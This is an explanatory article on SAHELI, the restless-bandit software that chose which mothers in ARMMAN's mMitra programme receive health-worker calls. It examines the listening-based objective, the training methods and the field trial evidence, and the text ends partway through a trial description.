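# Choosing the Objective When AI Allocates Scarce Help

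## How does software choose which mothers get a phone call?

Public programmes often have too few nurse visits, caseworker hours or phone calls for everyone who could benefit, and some now use software to decide who gets them. The people who run the programme choose a measurable quantity, called the objective, and the software looks for the allocation that makes it as large as possible. The objective is usually a proxy, a stand-in for the outcome they care about, because records of phone use or pill-taking arrive every day, while records of health arrive late or never.

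SAHELI, a system that scheduled phone calls to mothers in India from 2022 to 2025, is an unusually well-documented example. Its builders at Google and the Indian nonprofit ARMMAN published the model, the trials and much of the reasoning behind both.

### More mothers than callers

ARMMAN works on maternal and child health from Mumbai. In 2013 it started mMitra, a free service that phones women with recorded health advice through pregnancy and the baby's first year. The full course has 141 recordings over 21 months. Each woman chooses the language and time of day, and ARMMAN promises on its *mMitra* page to try each message nine times. About 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's international poverty line, so a service that needs only a cheap phone suits them.

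Many mothers stop listening, though the share depends on what is counted. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022), which describes the deployed system, reports that around 22% drop out within three months. *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program* (Taneja and Tambe, 2022) reports that about 40% gradually stopped engaging.

A live phone call from a health worker can bring some of them back. In these service calls, the health worker explains what the messages are for and sorts out practical problems, such as a wrong delivery date that triggers the wrong advice, a time slot when the woman's husband has the phone, or a number that has changed. But there are few health workers. At the time of the deployment paper, about 20,000 women were enrolling each month, and ARMMAN could make 1,000 service calls a week. That is roughly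 one call for every five new enrollees, even if no calls went to women who had joined earlier.

### Ways to hand out the calls

mMitra's standard practice was to make no outgoing service calls. A woman who wanted help placed a "missed call", ringing and hanging up before anyone answered, and ARMMAN rang her back. This costs her nothing, but it only helps women who want something from the programme badly enough to ask. It does little for someone who is drifting away.

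Another option was to call women in order of enrolment. Nonprofits often do something like this. Anyone can run it from a spreadsheet, it covers a fair cross-section of women, and staff can make more or fewer calls as their week allows. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, included it in their pilot because if calling in order worked, nobody would need the software.

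The project's first, more ambitious idea was to predict which women would drop out and then call them. In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) used the call records of 329,489 women who registered in 2018. They trained a neural network to predict, from each woman's registration details and first month of calls, whether she would listen properly to at least half of the calls she later picked up. The network identified 74% of the women who would not, compared with 70% for a simple rule that assumes each woman will carry on as she did in her first month.

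Calling the women whom the network flagged helped. In a pilot that began in October 2020, 37.6% of the flagged women in the group that health workers phoned became good listeners, compared with 23.3% of those whom nobody contacted. The team still moved on from this approach.

About a third of the women in the prediction dataset counted as low listeners, which was too many for the programme to phone. The prediction also gave no good way to choose among them, because a high risk of dropping out doesn't show whether a call would change the outcome. Calling the 23.3% who recovered with no contact would have wasted health workers' time. Women also lapse and come back in varying patterns, so a health worker can't use a single forecast made a month after registration to decide whether to call this week or next month.

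The programme needed to decide each week, under a fixed budget, where a call would do the most good. Nishtala and colleagues took a first step by adding a planning model to the drop-out predictor. By the 2021 pilot, the planning model was ranking women directly.

### The restless bandit

The model comes from a family of problems in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and has to decide which arms to pull. In the version that the mathematician Peter Whittle introduced in 1988, the gambler can pull several arms at each turn, and the machines are "restless," meaning they change whether or not anyone pulls them. That fits mMitra, where women often start and stop listening without any call from a health worker.

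Each woman is one arm. Every week she is in one of two states, engaged (1) or not engaged (0), depending on how much of that week's messages she listened to. Every week the planner takes one of two actions for her: a health worker calls, or nobody does. Four numbers then describe how she behaves:

- $p_0$: if she is not engaged and nobody calls, the chance that she is engaged next week
- $p_1$: the same chance if a health worker calls
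- $q_0$: if she is engaged and nobody calls, the chance that she is still engaged next week
- $q_1$: the same chance if a health worker calls

These four numbers are her transition probabilities. The model assumes that they stay constant and that her state next week depends only on her current state and whether she gets a call. It therefore treats a woman who lapsed last Tuesday the same as one who lapsed in March if their probabilities match.

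The planner earns one point for each engaged woman each week. Points further in the future count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every week of delay. If $s_{i,t}$ is the state of woman $i$ in week $t$, and $c_{i,t}$ is 1 when she gets a call, the problem is to choose the calls so as to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{i,t} \quad \text{while} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i,t} \le K \ \text{every week.}$$

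$N$ is the number of women and $K$ is the number of calls the staff can make.

The planner could treat each woman separately if calls were unlimited, but a budget of $K$ calls makes the problem hard. Calling one woman means not calling another, and this week's choices change who will need a call next week, so the best plan depends on everyone's state at once. In the 2021 pilot, the bandit managed a group of 7,668 women, and the number of possible combinations of their states has more than 2,300 digits. Computer scientists have proved that solving restless bandits exactly is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time. No known method for such problems stays practical as they grow.

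### A price for not calling

Whittle got around this by replacing the budget with a reward for not calling. Suppose the planner receives a reward for every week in which a woman gets no call. The planner would ignore a tiny reward and call whenever a call helps, but would never call anyone if the reward were huge. At some reward in between, calling this woman now and leaving her alone are equally good. That reward is her Whittle index, and it is higher when a call to her is worth more.

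The planner can compute the index for each woman separately, which turns one problem that is too large to solve into $N$ easy ones. Each week the software sorts the women by index and picks the top $K$.

A small example shows what the index picks up. Suppose that a call makes no difference to a woman who is already listening, so that $q_1 = q_0$. Then the index of a woman who has lapsed works out as

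$$W = \frac{\gamma\,(p_1 - p_0)}{1 - \gamma\,(q_0 - p_0)}.$$

The top line is how much a call raises her chance of listening next week. The bottom line accounts for how long the improvement lasts. Here are three invented women, none of them currently listening, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| | Listens next week, no call ($p_0$) | Listens next week, call ($p_1$) | Keeps listening once engaged ($q_0$) | Whittle index |
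|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Woman B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Woman C | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A call raises A's and B's chances of listening the next week by the same 30 percentage points, so a planner who looked only one week ahead would see no difference between them. But B comes and goes, and would probably return the next week without a call. A will stay away unless someone calls her, and will tend to keep listening if someone does, so her index is more than three times as high as B's.

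Without a call, A and C are equally likely to stay away, so a drop-out predictor would rank them together. The index puts C last because a call has little effect on her. It ranks women by the expected effect of a call, so a woman at very high risk can come out at the bottom. *Making every call count*, Tambe and Taneja's account for the general public, instead described the mMitra model as identifying the participants most at risk of disengaging.

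Mate and colleagues ran simulations on populations that mixed women like A, whom they called non-recoverable, with women like B, whom they called self-correcting. Planning only one week ahead sometimes did worse than picking names at random, while the Whittle ranking did well throughout. The mixture also matters in practice, because 48% of the women in the real pilot were non-recoverable, which the researchers defined as having less than a 0.2 chance of coming back without a call.

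The index is still a heuristic. It is well defined only under a condition called indexability: if the planner would leave a woman alone at one payment, the planner would also leave her alone at any higher payment. Nishtala and colleagues used the index without proving that this condition held, on the grounds that the index tends to work anyway. When indexability and some further technical conditions hold, the ranking gets close to the best possible plan as the number of women grows.

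### Where the four numbers come from

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but in practice nobody knows them. A woman who enrolled yesterday has no listening history. Even among women with long histories, hardly any have received a service call, so there is very little evidence about $p_1$ and $q_1$.

The team therefore grouped past participants who behaved alike when nobody called them, and estimated one set of four probabilities for each group from its members' pooled data. They then trained a second model to predict a new woman's group from what she told the health worker at registration, such as her age, education, family income and number of children. The pilot used 40 groups and the deployed system used 20.

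Verma and colleagues compared the predicted no-call probabilities with the real ones and found a mean absolute error of 0.40. This is a large error, since guessing 0.5 for every woman could never miss by more than 0.5. Waiting for six weeks of listening data reduced the error only to 0.37 and put more of the women into a few large groups. Large groups are a problem because women in the same group and state have the same index, so the software can only choose among them at random. The team therefore kept using registration details alone.

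With 20 groups and two states, the whole programme has 40 possible scores. The software can compute them once and look them up afterwards, which suited a nonprofit with little money for computing.

The ranking is coarse, but it picks very different women than calling in order of enrolment does. In the first week of the 2021 pilot, all of the bandit's calls went to women who weren't listening, compared with 64% of the calls made in order of enrolment. The bandit chose women from only four of the 40 groups, in which a call had a good chance of success, while the enrolment list included women from 20.

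### One week of the system

A health worker first registers a woman, at a hospital or at her home, and enters her details in ARMMAN's database. A telecoms company then sends her the recorded messages and returns a log of how long she stayed on each call or why the call failed.

At the start of each week a scheduled job runs on a modest rented server at Google. It works with anonymised records. First it sets aside every woman who has listened to nothing for six weeks, since ARMMAN's experience was that many of these numbers were wrong or out of service, or belonged to someone who wasn't pregnant. It also rests anyone who has had a service call recently. The resting period was originally three weeks, but in pilot tests a first call brought back about 30% of lapsed women and a repeat three weeks later only 20%, so the team and ARMMAN lengthened it to twelve. (To save computing time, the index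 calculation treats the rest as permanent, as if each woman could only ever get one call.)

For the women who remain, the job uses each one's group and her state in the latest week to look up her index, then sorts the list by index and keeps the top $K$. The names go back to ARMMAN's database, and an app assigns them at random to health workers, based on how much time each has that week. Each health worker sees on her phone which women to call and how many attempts she has already made, up to a maximum of three. She can open a record to read about earlier calls, and she decides what to say. The team considered automating the conversation too, but decided that software could help most by choosing whom to call.

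### The project from 2020 to 2025, and after

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a summary by members of the project team, dates the project's start to spring 2020. The team spent that year on the drop-out predictor and its call pilot. The restless bandit had its first field test in April 2021, a seven-week trial with 23,003 women. It cut the loss of listeners by about 30% compared with making no outgoing calls. ARMMAN put the system into regular use in April 2022, and the project ended in summer 2025.

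SAHELI's builders say it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers, well short of the million that Verma and colleagues had expected by the end of 2023. At 1,000 calls a week, a little over three years of operation comes to around 170,000 calls, so the software ranked at least half of those mothers but never selected them for a call.

ARMMAN has since changed the focus of its city programme, which in Mumbai is now called MaMitra and follows high-risk pregnancies through public hospitals. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2025), which covers April to June, lists six conditions that staff look for: anaemia, hypertension, diabetes, hypothyroidism, a previous caesarean and a poor obstetric history. Women who have one get extra recorded messages about it. Almost a third of the roughly 9,800 women who registered that quarter counted as high-risk. By March 2026, according to ARMMAN's *Quarterly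 Impact Report* (2026), the programme covered 38 public health facilities in Mumbai and five hospitals in Pune, and more than 6,500 women were using a chatbot that answers their questions at any hour. The report describes AI chatbots for mothers and for health workers, but no AI system for choosing whom to phone.

Google's researchers turned to Kilkari, the far larger national message service that ARMMAN runs with the Indian government. Their model for Kilkari learns what time of day each woman tends to pick up, and doesn't ration anything. In a pilot with about 17,500 participants in the state of Odisha, it raised pick-up rates by up to 12% in some time slots.

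ARMMAN still makes live calls. In the first three months of 2026, its counsellors spoke by phone to 4,221 caregivers about childcare and nutrition. The calls were part of a programme called Swasth Kadam, which finds families by screening young children and enrolling those who are moderately underweight.

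## What was the software told to maximise?

SAHELI's main objective was listening, according to *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a trial ARMMAN ran in 2024. mMitra exists to improve the health of mothers and babies, but the calculation included no measure of health.

After deciding to maximise listening, the team still had to settle how much of a message a woman must hear for it to count as listening, whether some women or messages matter more than others, how far ahead to plan, and how soon the same woman could have another call. Each of these decisions can change who gets a call.

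### One point for an engaged week

The planner receives one point for each week a woman is engaged and none for any other week. Mate and colleagues award the point for the state she is in now, while Verma and colleagues, describing the deployed system, award it for the state she moves into next. Both versions produce the same ranking, because a call cannot change the current week.

A woman counts as engaged if she stays on at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds that week. The researchers chose this definition with ARMMAN's specialists. Messages last one to two minutes and average about one, so 30 seconds is about half of a typical message. The rule seems sensible because it screens out people who pick up and hang up straight away.

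The scoring also discards most of what the phone log contains. A woman who hangs up after 29 seconds scores 0 and one who hangs up after 31 scores 1. mMitra sends about three messages every two weeks, and a woman who hears two full messages in a week earns the same single point as a woman who hears half of one. A woman whose phone is always off and a woman who answers every message but hangs up after ten seconds both score 0, although they probably need different kinds of help.

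The researchers used richer measures to set up and judge their trials, but left them out of the reward. In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues also recorded, for a 2022 trial of two versions of the software, how long women listened on average, how many messages they heard for more than 30 seconds, and what share of the scheduled messages connected. Dasgupta and colleagues balanced the groups in their trial on listening at five thresholds, from 1 second to 100.

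There is a good argument for a crude reward, though. With two states, the team has to estimate four transition probabilities for each woman or group of women. With five levels of listening, it would have to estimate 40, which is hard when hardly anyone in the records had ever had a service call. Partial credit is mathematically possible, and Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested a five-level version on simulated populations, with the reward rising in equal steps from 0 to 1. They kept two levels for ARMMAN's real data.

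### Every woman and every message counts the same

The objective adds up these points over all the women without weighting them, so a week of listening counts the same for a woman with an uncomplicated second pregnancy as for a woman with severe anaemia.

The planner loses one point when a woman misses a week, whatever that week's message was about. ARMMAN's survey for the 2024 trial, which followed the content of the messages, asked mothers about iron tablets, giving the first milk within an hour of birth, keeping the umbilical cord clean, and how a three-month-old baby reacts when they talk to it.

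With equal weights, nobody has to decide whose listening matters more. But ARMMAN's staff wanted calls to favour women with lower incomes and less education, and the reward has no term for either. Verma and colleagues checked afterwards that the calls did favour these women, and left adding this preference to the objective for future work. The system therefore gave ARMMAN the result it wanted partly by luck. A new group of women or a new version of the model could have reversed that result without any change in the objective.

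### What one call is worth

A small calculation shows how these choices turn into a ranking. For a woman who isn't engaged this week, it compares one call now with no calls at all to find how many extra points the call earns.

The answer depends on two numbers. The first is her *lift*, $p_1 - p_0$ in the previous section's notation, which is how much a health worker's call raises her chance of engaging next week. The second is $r = q_0 - p_0$, her chance of staying engaged without a call minus her chance of becoming engaged without one. It measures how much being engaged one week helps her to be engaged the next.

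In the first week, the call raises her chance of engaging by the lift. After that nobody calls her, so if her chance of being engaged in some week is $x$, her chance in the following week is

$$x\,q_0 + (1-x)\,p_0 = p_0 + r x.$$

Now compare the same woman with and without the call. The $p_0$ is there in both cases and drops out of the difference, so the advantage from the call shrinks by a factor of $r$ every week. It starts at the lift, then falls to $r$ times the lift, then to $r^2$ times the lift, and so on. Discounting each week by $\gamma$ and adding them up gives

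$$\gamma\,\text{lift} + \gamma^2 r\,\text{lift} + \gamma^3 r^2\,\text{lift} + \dots = \frac{\gamma \times \text{lift}}{1 - \gamma r}.$$

Here are three more invented women, none of them engaged, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| | Lift | $r$ | Gain from one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Bina | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chitra | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

If there is only one call to make, Asha gets it. The call initially raises Bina's chance of listening by nearly as much, but she often starts and stops listening, and by the second week the increase is only 2.5 percentage points. Chitra would keep more of her gain, but the call hardly affects her to begin with.

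These figures are the gain from a single call. The full Whittle index generally differs because it also accounts for calls in later weeks. The two agree in some special cases, including the one in the previous section, where a call does nothing for a woman who is already listening.

The gain is measured in engaged weeks, with later weeks discounted, so calling Asha adds about three quarters of an engaged week. An engaged week would have to do about 5.85 times as much good for Chitra as for Asha before the call should go to Chitra. The model scores an engaged week as 1 for everybody, so it ranks the women as if a week did each of them the same amount of good.

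### How far ahead to plan

Mate and colleagues say only that the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, as do Verma and colleagues for the deployed system. Wang and colleagues give 0.99 for their simulated populations in the main text, but in an appendix they give 0.59 for all their experiments. One of these figures may be a misprint.

Discount factors ($\gamma$) of 0.99 and 0.59 would lead to very different plans. A common rule of thumb puts the planning horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$ periods. For 0.99 this is 100 weeks, which is longer than the whole 21-month programme, and for 0.59 it is about two and a half weeks. At 0.59, a week of listening six weeks from now counts for only 4% as much as a week of listening today.

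The choice of discount factor can also reverse the order of two women. A fourth hypothetical woman, Divya, has a lift of only 0.13 but an $r$ of 0.70, which means a call rarely works on her, but the effect lasts when it does. At a discount factor of 0.99, her gain is 0.42 and Bina's is 0.27, so Divya ranks first. At 0.59, Divya's gain is 0.13 and Bina's is 0.16, so Bina ranks first. A programme would rank Divya higher if it aimed to build a lasting habit of listening, and Bina higher if it aimed to have as many women as possible hear next week's message.

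It's hard to think of a health reason for a steep discount. Advice for a baby's ninth month isn't obviously worth less than advice for its first. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and partly allows for forecasts getting worse with time. Mate and colleagues note that their method would also work with the average reward per week, which needs no discount.

The sum has no end because the model has no date on which a woman finishes the programme, though mMitra's messages stop after the baby's first year. This barely matters for Asha, since three quarters of her gain arrives within three weeks. It matters more for a woman with a very high $r$ who is about to finish, because her calculated gain from a call includes listening in weeks when there will be no messages to hear.

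### How soon to call again

The rest period after a call isn't part of the reward, but it limits what the planner can achieve. The model represents it as "sleeping states", a series of extra states that a woman passes through after a call, during which the planner can't choose her. A twelve-week rest takes 26 states, while treating the rest as permanent takes only four and makes the calculation 25 times faster.

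By the 2024 trial, the shortcut had become the rule. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, each woman could have only one service call, both in the trial and in the deployed system. ARMMAN had discouraged repeat calls to women whose listening hadn't changed, and the researchers describe the single call as more effective and respectful. A woman who gets a service call this week therefore can't get another one later.

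The published evidence for spacing out calls is the 30% and 20% success rates from the pilot tests, and it is weaker than it looks. Every woman in the repeat group had either not responded to the first call or responded and lapsed again, so this group was probably harder to bring back by any means.

The percentages also leave out how many women would have returned without a call. If that was 15% of the first group and 5% of the repeat group, both kinds of call raised the chance of returning by the same 15 points. Even if a repeat call is less effective than the first call to the same woman, it could still do more than a first call to someone much lower on the list. ARMMAN's other reason, that a woman who has ignored one call may not want a second, may be the better one.

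### From a call to better health

Ranking Asha ahead of Chitra is right only if a week of listening does roughly as much good for both of them. For a call to do good, it must get a woman to listen, the listening must teach her something, she must act on what she learned, and her health or her baby's must improve as a result. The reward measures only the listening, so using it means assuming that the later steps follow.

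In their 2026 summary of the project, Verma and colleagues call listening a strong proxy and say that the ultimate measure is whether health behaviour changes. For most of the project, the case for a health benefit combined two separate findings, that calls raised listening and that regular listening to mMitra improved knowledge and health. In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024), the team tried to measure the calls' effect on behaviour directly. The result was inconclusive, and they planned a new study with a narrower group of women and different survey questions.

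Combining the two findings is reasonable as a working assumption, but it can be wrong. The women in the second finding listened regularly. A woman who starts listening again because a health worker rang her may pay less attention than they did, or may have stopped because the messages weren't much use to her.

Many scheduled calls go unanswered. In the 2024 trial, 3,469 of the 4,495 women the software selected (77%) picked up. When a call does go through, it can help in ways the reward doesn't count. Verma and colleagues describe a follow-up a year after a set of service calls, in which 134 people remembered the call. Thirteen of them said it had corrected the delivery date, so that they now received the right information. That correction makes every later message more useful, but it adds to the reward only if the woman also listens more often. The reward also leaves out the health worker's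 own advice during the call.

The phone log also doesn't record who is listening. Four of the 134 people in the follow-up said they hadn't asked their wives whether the call had helped, so husbands were evidently answering some of the phones. If a message plays to a husband for 31 seconds, the week still counts as engaged. Perhaps it should if he passes the advice on, but the log doesn't record that either.

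The objective counts a woman's fortieth engaged week the same as her first, but her knowledge probably doesn't grow so steadily. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the messages repeat the most important information at different times, so a woman who already hears most of them may learn little from a few more. General advice on pregnancy and babies is also so widely available elsewhere that ARMMAN built its survey around the messages that only mMitra provides. A woman with a good clinic nearby and an experienced mother-in-law loses less by missing a week than a woman with neither.

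A woman can know that she should take calcium after giving birth and still not take it, because she has run out of tablets, can't afford more, or doesn't decide what the household buys. None of this appears in the record of an engaged week. ARMMAN's survey asked mothers whether they had discussed the messages with their husbands or families, which suggests that its staff thought the household mattered.

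The same behaviour improves some women's health more than others'. Iron tablets, for example, help most when a woman is short of iron. Other dangers, such as a haemorrhage during delivery, depend far more on the hospital than on anything a mother does at home. The 2024 trial found gains on a few of its survey questions, but its survey covered supplements and knowledge, and the trial didn't track mothers' later illnesses.

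The good that an engaged week does for a woman is roughly the product of the last three effects: listening on knowledge, knowledge on behaviour, and behaviour on health. Fairly modest differences in each can therefore multiply into a large one. If each effect were twice as strong for Chitra as for Asha, an engaged week would do eight times as much good for Chitra, well above the 5.85 times needed for the call to go to her. Nobody has measured these effects for individual women, and the real differences might be much smaller or favour Asha.

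### Training the model to predict

Even if listening were the right objective, the software wouldn't automatically maximise it. The ranking depends on transition probabilities that a model predicts, and there is more than one way to train the model.

The first deployed version used two-stage learning, in which a model learns to predict behaviour as accurately as possible and the software then computes Whittle indices from the predictions. In a later form, the model is a small neural network that takes a woman's registration details and outputs her four probabilities. Training compares these probabilities with what past women did from week to week, and penalises the network for giving a low probability to something that happened. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. To do this it uses the gradient, which measures how much the penalty changes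 when each weight changes slightly.

This penalty treats all prediction errors alike, whether or not they affect who gets a call. In the ARMMAN data that Wang and colleagues used, health workers called about 18 women a week in each group of 639, so nearly all the evidence was about women who weren't called. A network can score well by making accurate predictions for those women and still be very bad at predicting the effect of a call, even though the ranking depends on that prediction.

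### Training the model on the objective

Decision-focused learning uses the same network but trains it on a different score. The software takes the predicted probabilities $P$, computes the Whittle indices $W$, turns those into a policy $\pi$ for choosing whom to call, and estimates how much engagement that policy would have produced. It then adjusts the network's weights $w$ to raise this estimate, which Wang and colleagues write as Eval. The gradient is a product of four parts:

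$$\frac{d\,\text{Eval}}{dw} = \frac{d\,\text{Eval}}{d\pi} \cdot \frac{d\pi}{dW} \cdot \frac{dW}{dP} \cdot \frac{dP}{dw}.$$

Reading from the right, a small change in the weights changes the predicted probabilities, which changes the indices, which changes who gets called, which changes the estimated engagement.

The two middle parts were the obstacle. Picking the top $K$ women from a sorted list gives no useful gradient, because a small rise in a woman's index usually doesn't change who is picked, until at some point it moves her into the top $K$ all at once. Wang and colleagues replaced the strict cut-off with a soft one that gives every woman a probability of getting a call, so a small rise in her index produces a small rise in that probability.

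They also needed to know how the index responds to the probabilities. Software normally finds the index by repeatedly narrowing the range in which it can lie, and that procedure has no gradient. But once the software knows the best action in each state, the index is the solution to a set of linear equations (three for a woman with two states). That solution changes smoothly with the probabilities, so they could calculate its gradient.

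In the formula for one call, an extra 0.1 of lift adds 0.24 to Asha's gain but only 0.10 to Bina's, because the effect lasts longer for Asha. An error in Asha's estimated lift is therefore more likely to send the call to the wrong woman than the same error in Bina's, and decision-focused learning gives more weight to avoiding such errors.

The remaining difficulty is estimating what a policy would have achieved from records of calls that health workers made under a different policy. The usual method gives more weight to past weeks in which the health workers did what the new policy would have done, and it normally follows each person's whole history. ARMMAN had only one history for each woman, so the standard formula gives the listening that actually happened, whatever the new policy is.

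Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting each history into one-week pieces and weighting each piece separately. This credits an engaged week only to that week's decision, so the training score itself roughly approximates the long-run sum the planner is supposed to maximise.

Decision-focused learning still seems to be more accurate than two-stage learning where accuracy affects who gets called. For the 2022 trial, Verma and colleagues trained both kinds of model on five weeks of records from 19,000 women, then compared the predictions with how women behaved during the trial. Decision-focused learning had a higher mean absolute error overall (0.31, compared with 0.25 for two-stage learning), but a slightly lower one among the women whom the software should have picked in hindsight (0.35, compared with 0.37). Its list of women to call overlapped with the ideal list by 41%, compared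 with 22% for two-stage learning. The "true" probabilities in this comparison are noisy too, because they come from only a few weeks of each woman's behaviour, but the decision-focused group also did better on engagement in the trial itself.

Wang and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink with plenty of data, because a model that predicts everyone accurately will also rank them well. ARMMAN's records of service calls were sparse, so the choice of method mattered.

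### What better training leaves alone

The ideal list in that comparison contains the women with the highest true Whittle index, which is calculated from the reward already chosen. In their 2026 summary, Verma and colleagues describe the flaw in two-stage learning as a mismatch between predictive accuracy and the programme's goal, which they give as "higher listenership of beneficiaries". Decision-focused learning reduces that mismatch, but all four parts of its gradient link the network's weights to the engagement in the phone records. To account for welfare, it would need another part for how much an engaged week improves each woman's health, and ARMMAN had no data to estimate that.

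Better training can even reduce welfare. Suppose an engaged week does ten times as much good for Chitra as for Asha. A badly trained model that overestimated Chitra's lift would sometimes give her the call, while a well-trained model would give it to Asha. Moving the call from Chitra to Asha would raise the objective from 0.12 to 0.73 but reduce the good the call does, measured in weeks of Asha's listening, from about 1.25 to 0.73.

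Whole groups of women could lose calls in a similar way. When Wang and colleagues compared the women each method would have picked from ARMMAN's records, mothers who had already given birth made up 13% of the two-stage choices and 2.8% of the decision-focused ones. Both methods used the same reward, so the drop came from the change in training alone. Dasgupta and colleagues note that women are much less likely to keep taking their supplements after the birth than before it, and blame this mainly on a lack of counselling from health workers, so it isn't clear that pregnant women need the calls more.

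## Did the calls it chose raise engagement?

The team built SAHELI to raise listening, and in 2021 and 2022 it tested whether the calls did so in four trials and one comparison during regular use. In two of the trials, the group that got software-chosen calls listened more than a group that got no calls, and the difference was statistically significant. In the other two, the software's calls made no significant difference. Even in the successful trials, every ten calls added only three or four weeks of listening.

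### The 2021 pilot

Mate and colleagues randomly split 23,003 women who had registered between mid-February and mid-March 2021 into three groups of about 7,668. The bandit chose whom to call in one group, health workers called women in order of enrolment in another, and the third group got no outgoing calls. Women in all three groups could still ask for a call. The health workers didn't know which group a woman was in. The pilot ran for seven weeks from 26 April. Each of the two called groups got about 225 calls a week, enough to reach a fifth of each group over the pilot.

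The no-call group had 1,944 "engagement drops" over the seven weeks. The bandit group had 622 fewer (32%), and the enrolment-order group had 101 fewer (5%).

The difference between the bandit and no calls had a p-value of 0.044, below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the calls had no effect, a gap at least this large would still turn up by chance about 4% of the time. Calling in order of enrolment had no detectable effect compared with no calls (p = 0.74).

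To test the ranking itself, the bandit group has to be compared with the enrolment-order group, which got the same number of calls. Here the p-value was 0.098. Mate and colleagues call this significant, using a looser threshold of 0.1. The evidence that the software beats working down a list is therefore weaker than the evidence that its calls beat no calls at all. (They also give the average effect per woman in this comparison as 0.0068 drops. Their totals imply about 0.068, so this is probably a misprint.)

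### What a prevented drop is

For each woman in each week, the researchers compared her engagement with her engagement just before the pilot:

$$\text{drop}_i(t) = s_i(0) - s_i(t)$$

A woman's drop in a given week is 1 if she was listening at the start and isn't now, −1 if she wasn't listening and now is, and 0 if nothing has changed. The total is the sum over all women and all weeks. A woman who lapses for five weeks adds 5 to the total, and one who starts listening and continues for five weeks subtracts 5.

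The 622 "prevented drops" are weeks of listening, not women, and much of the gain is probably from women who started listening again. The bandit's first-week calls all went to women who weren't listening, so they couldn't stop a listener from lapsing that week, but they could bring women back and might then help to keep them. Re-engagement of this kind is still useful.

The 1,944 is also a net figure, because women who came back cancel out women who lapsed. On average, the no-call group had 278 fewer engaged women than the 3,661 it started with, a fall of less than 8%. The 32% is a share of that fairly small decline. If more women had come back without calls, the same 622 could have been a reduction of 100% or more.

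### An uneven start

In the week before the pilot's calls began, the bandit group had 90 fewer engaged women than the no-call group. Mate and colleagues allowed for this by measuring each group's drops from its own starting point, but this adjustment is as large as the result. If both groups had the same number of engaged women each week after that, the group that started 90 lower would record 90 fewer drops a week, or 630 over seven weeks.

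The published totals also show how much listening each group did. Multiplying the starting number by seven and subtracting the drops gives the number of engaged weeks:

| Group | Engaged at the start | Drops over seven weeks | Engaged weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 3,661 | 1,944 | 23,683 |
| Enrolment order | 3,647 | 1,843 | 23,686 |
| Bandit | 3,571 | 1,322 | 23,675 |

If the published figures are right, all three groups did almost exactly the same amount of listening.

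This doesn't prove that the calls did nothing. If the women in the bandit group were already less keen listeners, the group should have stayed behind, and the calls may have helped it catch up. But if the gap was just chance in one week's listening, much of it would have closed without the calls. The gap was probably partly real and partly chance, since one week's listening partly predicts the next. The regression behind the p-value adjusts for registration details such as age and education, but it treats the whole starting gap as a real difference between the groups.

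A later reanalysis, *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023), is more favourable to the bandit. Most women in such a trial never get a call, and changes in their listening that are unrelated to the software can hide its effect. The reanalysis looks for women who would have had the same treatment if they had swapped groups, and averages their results across the groups. This raised the estimate from 622 prevented drops to 815. The averaging should also cancel some of the chance differences between the groups at the start, so the result is evidence that the calls worked. But the new estimate has no margin of error, and the researchers note that the true value is unknown.

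### Who came back after a call

Mate and colleagues also followed the women who weren't listening when they got a call in the first week. By week seven, 31.2% of those in the bandit group were listening, compared with 13.7% in the enrolment-order group. The bandit's calls appear to have been more than twice as effective.

But the two methods called different women. The bandit favoured groups with a high predicted chance of listening after a call, and some of these women may have been likely to come back anyway. Suppose that 25% of the bandit's picks and 7% of the other method's picks would have returned without a call. Then the calls would have added between six and seven percentage points in both groups, and the bandit's calls would have been no more effective.

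A fair test would compare the women the bandit picked with the women in the no-call group whom it would have picked. The difference would show the effect of the calls on engagement.

### Two repeats without a clear gain

The pilot helped persuade ARMMAN to adopt the system, but two more field tests of the same approach didn't reproduce its result. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports both. The first began in January 2022 with 44,000 women and ran for five weeks, with 250 calls a week in each group. ARMMAN put the system into regular use in April, and the second test followed in May, with 15,000 women and 175 calls a week. Neither test prevented a significant number of drops.

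(The same paper gives 125 calls a week for the 2021 pilot. The original figure of 225 is more likely, because 125 a week would have reached only 11% of the women, not a fifth.)

The model's average error in predicting transition probabilities was 0.33 in the pilot and 0.30 in May 2022, so worse predictions don't explain why the calls did less in May. The researchers also measured how far each of the top 200 women on each week's list was from her "true" place in the ranking, as a share of the whole list. The average distance was 0.44 in the pilot, 0.50 in January and 0.49 in May.

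Picking names at random would score close to 0.5 on this measure. The ranking did only somewhat better than that in the pilot and hardly better in the two repeats.

The measure is rough, though. More than 80% of the women never got a call, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have responded by looking at women who behaved similarly. And with only three studies, any measure has a one-in-six chance of putting them in the right order by luck.

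### The decision-focused trial

In *Case Study*, Verma and colleagues describe the next trial, which compared two ways of training the model. It included three groups of 3,000 women who had registered between April and June 2022. A model trained with two-stage learning chose whom to call in the first group, a model trained with decision-focused learning chose in the second, and the third group got no calls. Health workers made 300 calls a week in each of the first two groups for six weeks, and the team tracked listening for four more. The researchers made sure the groups started with the same level of engagement, which avoids the pilot's problem.

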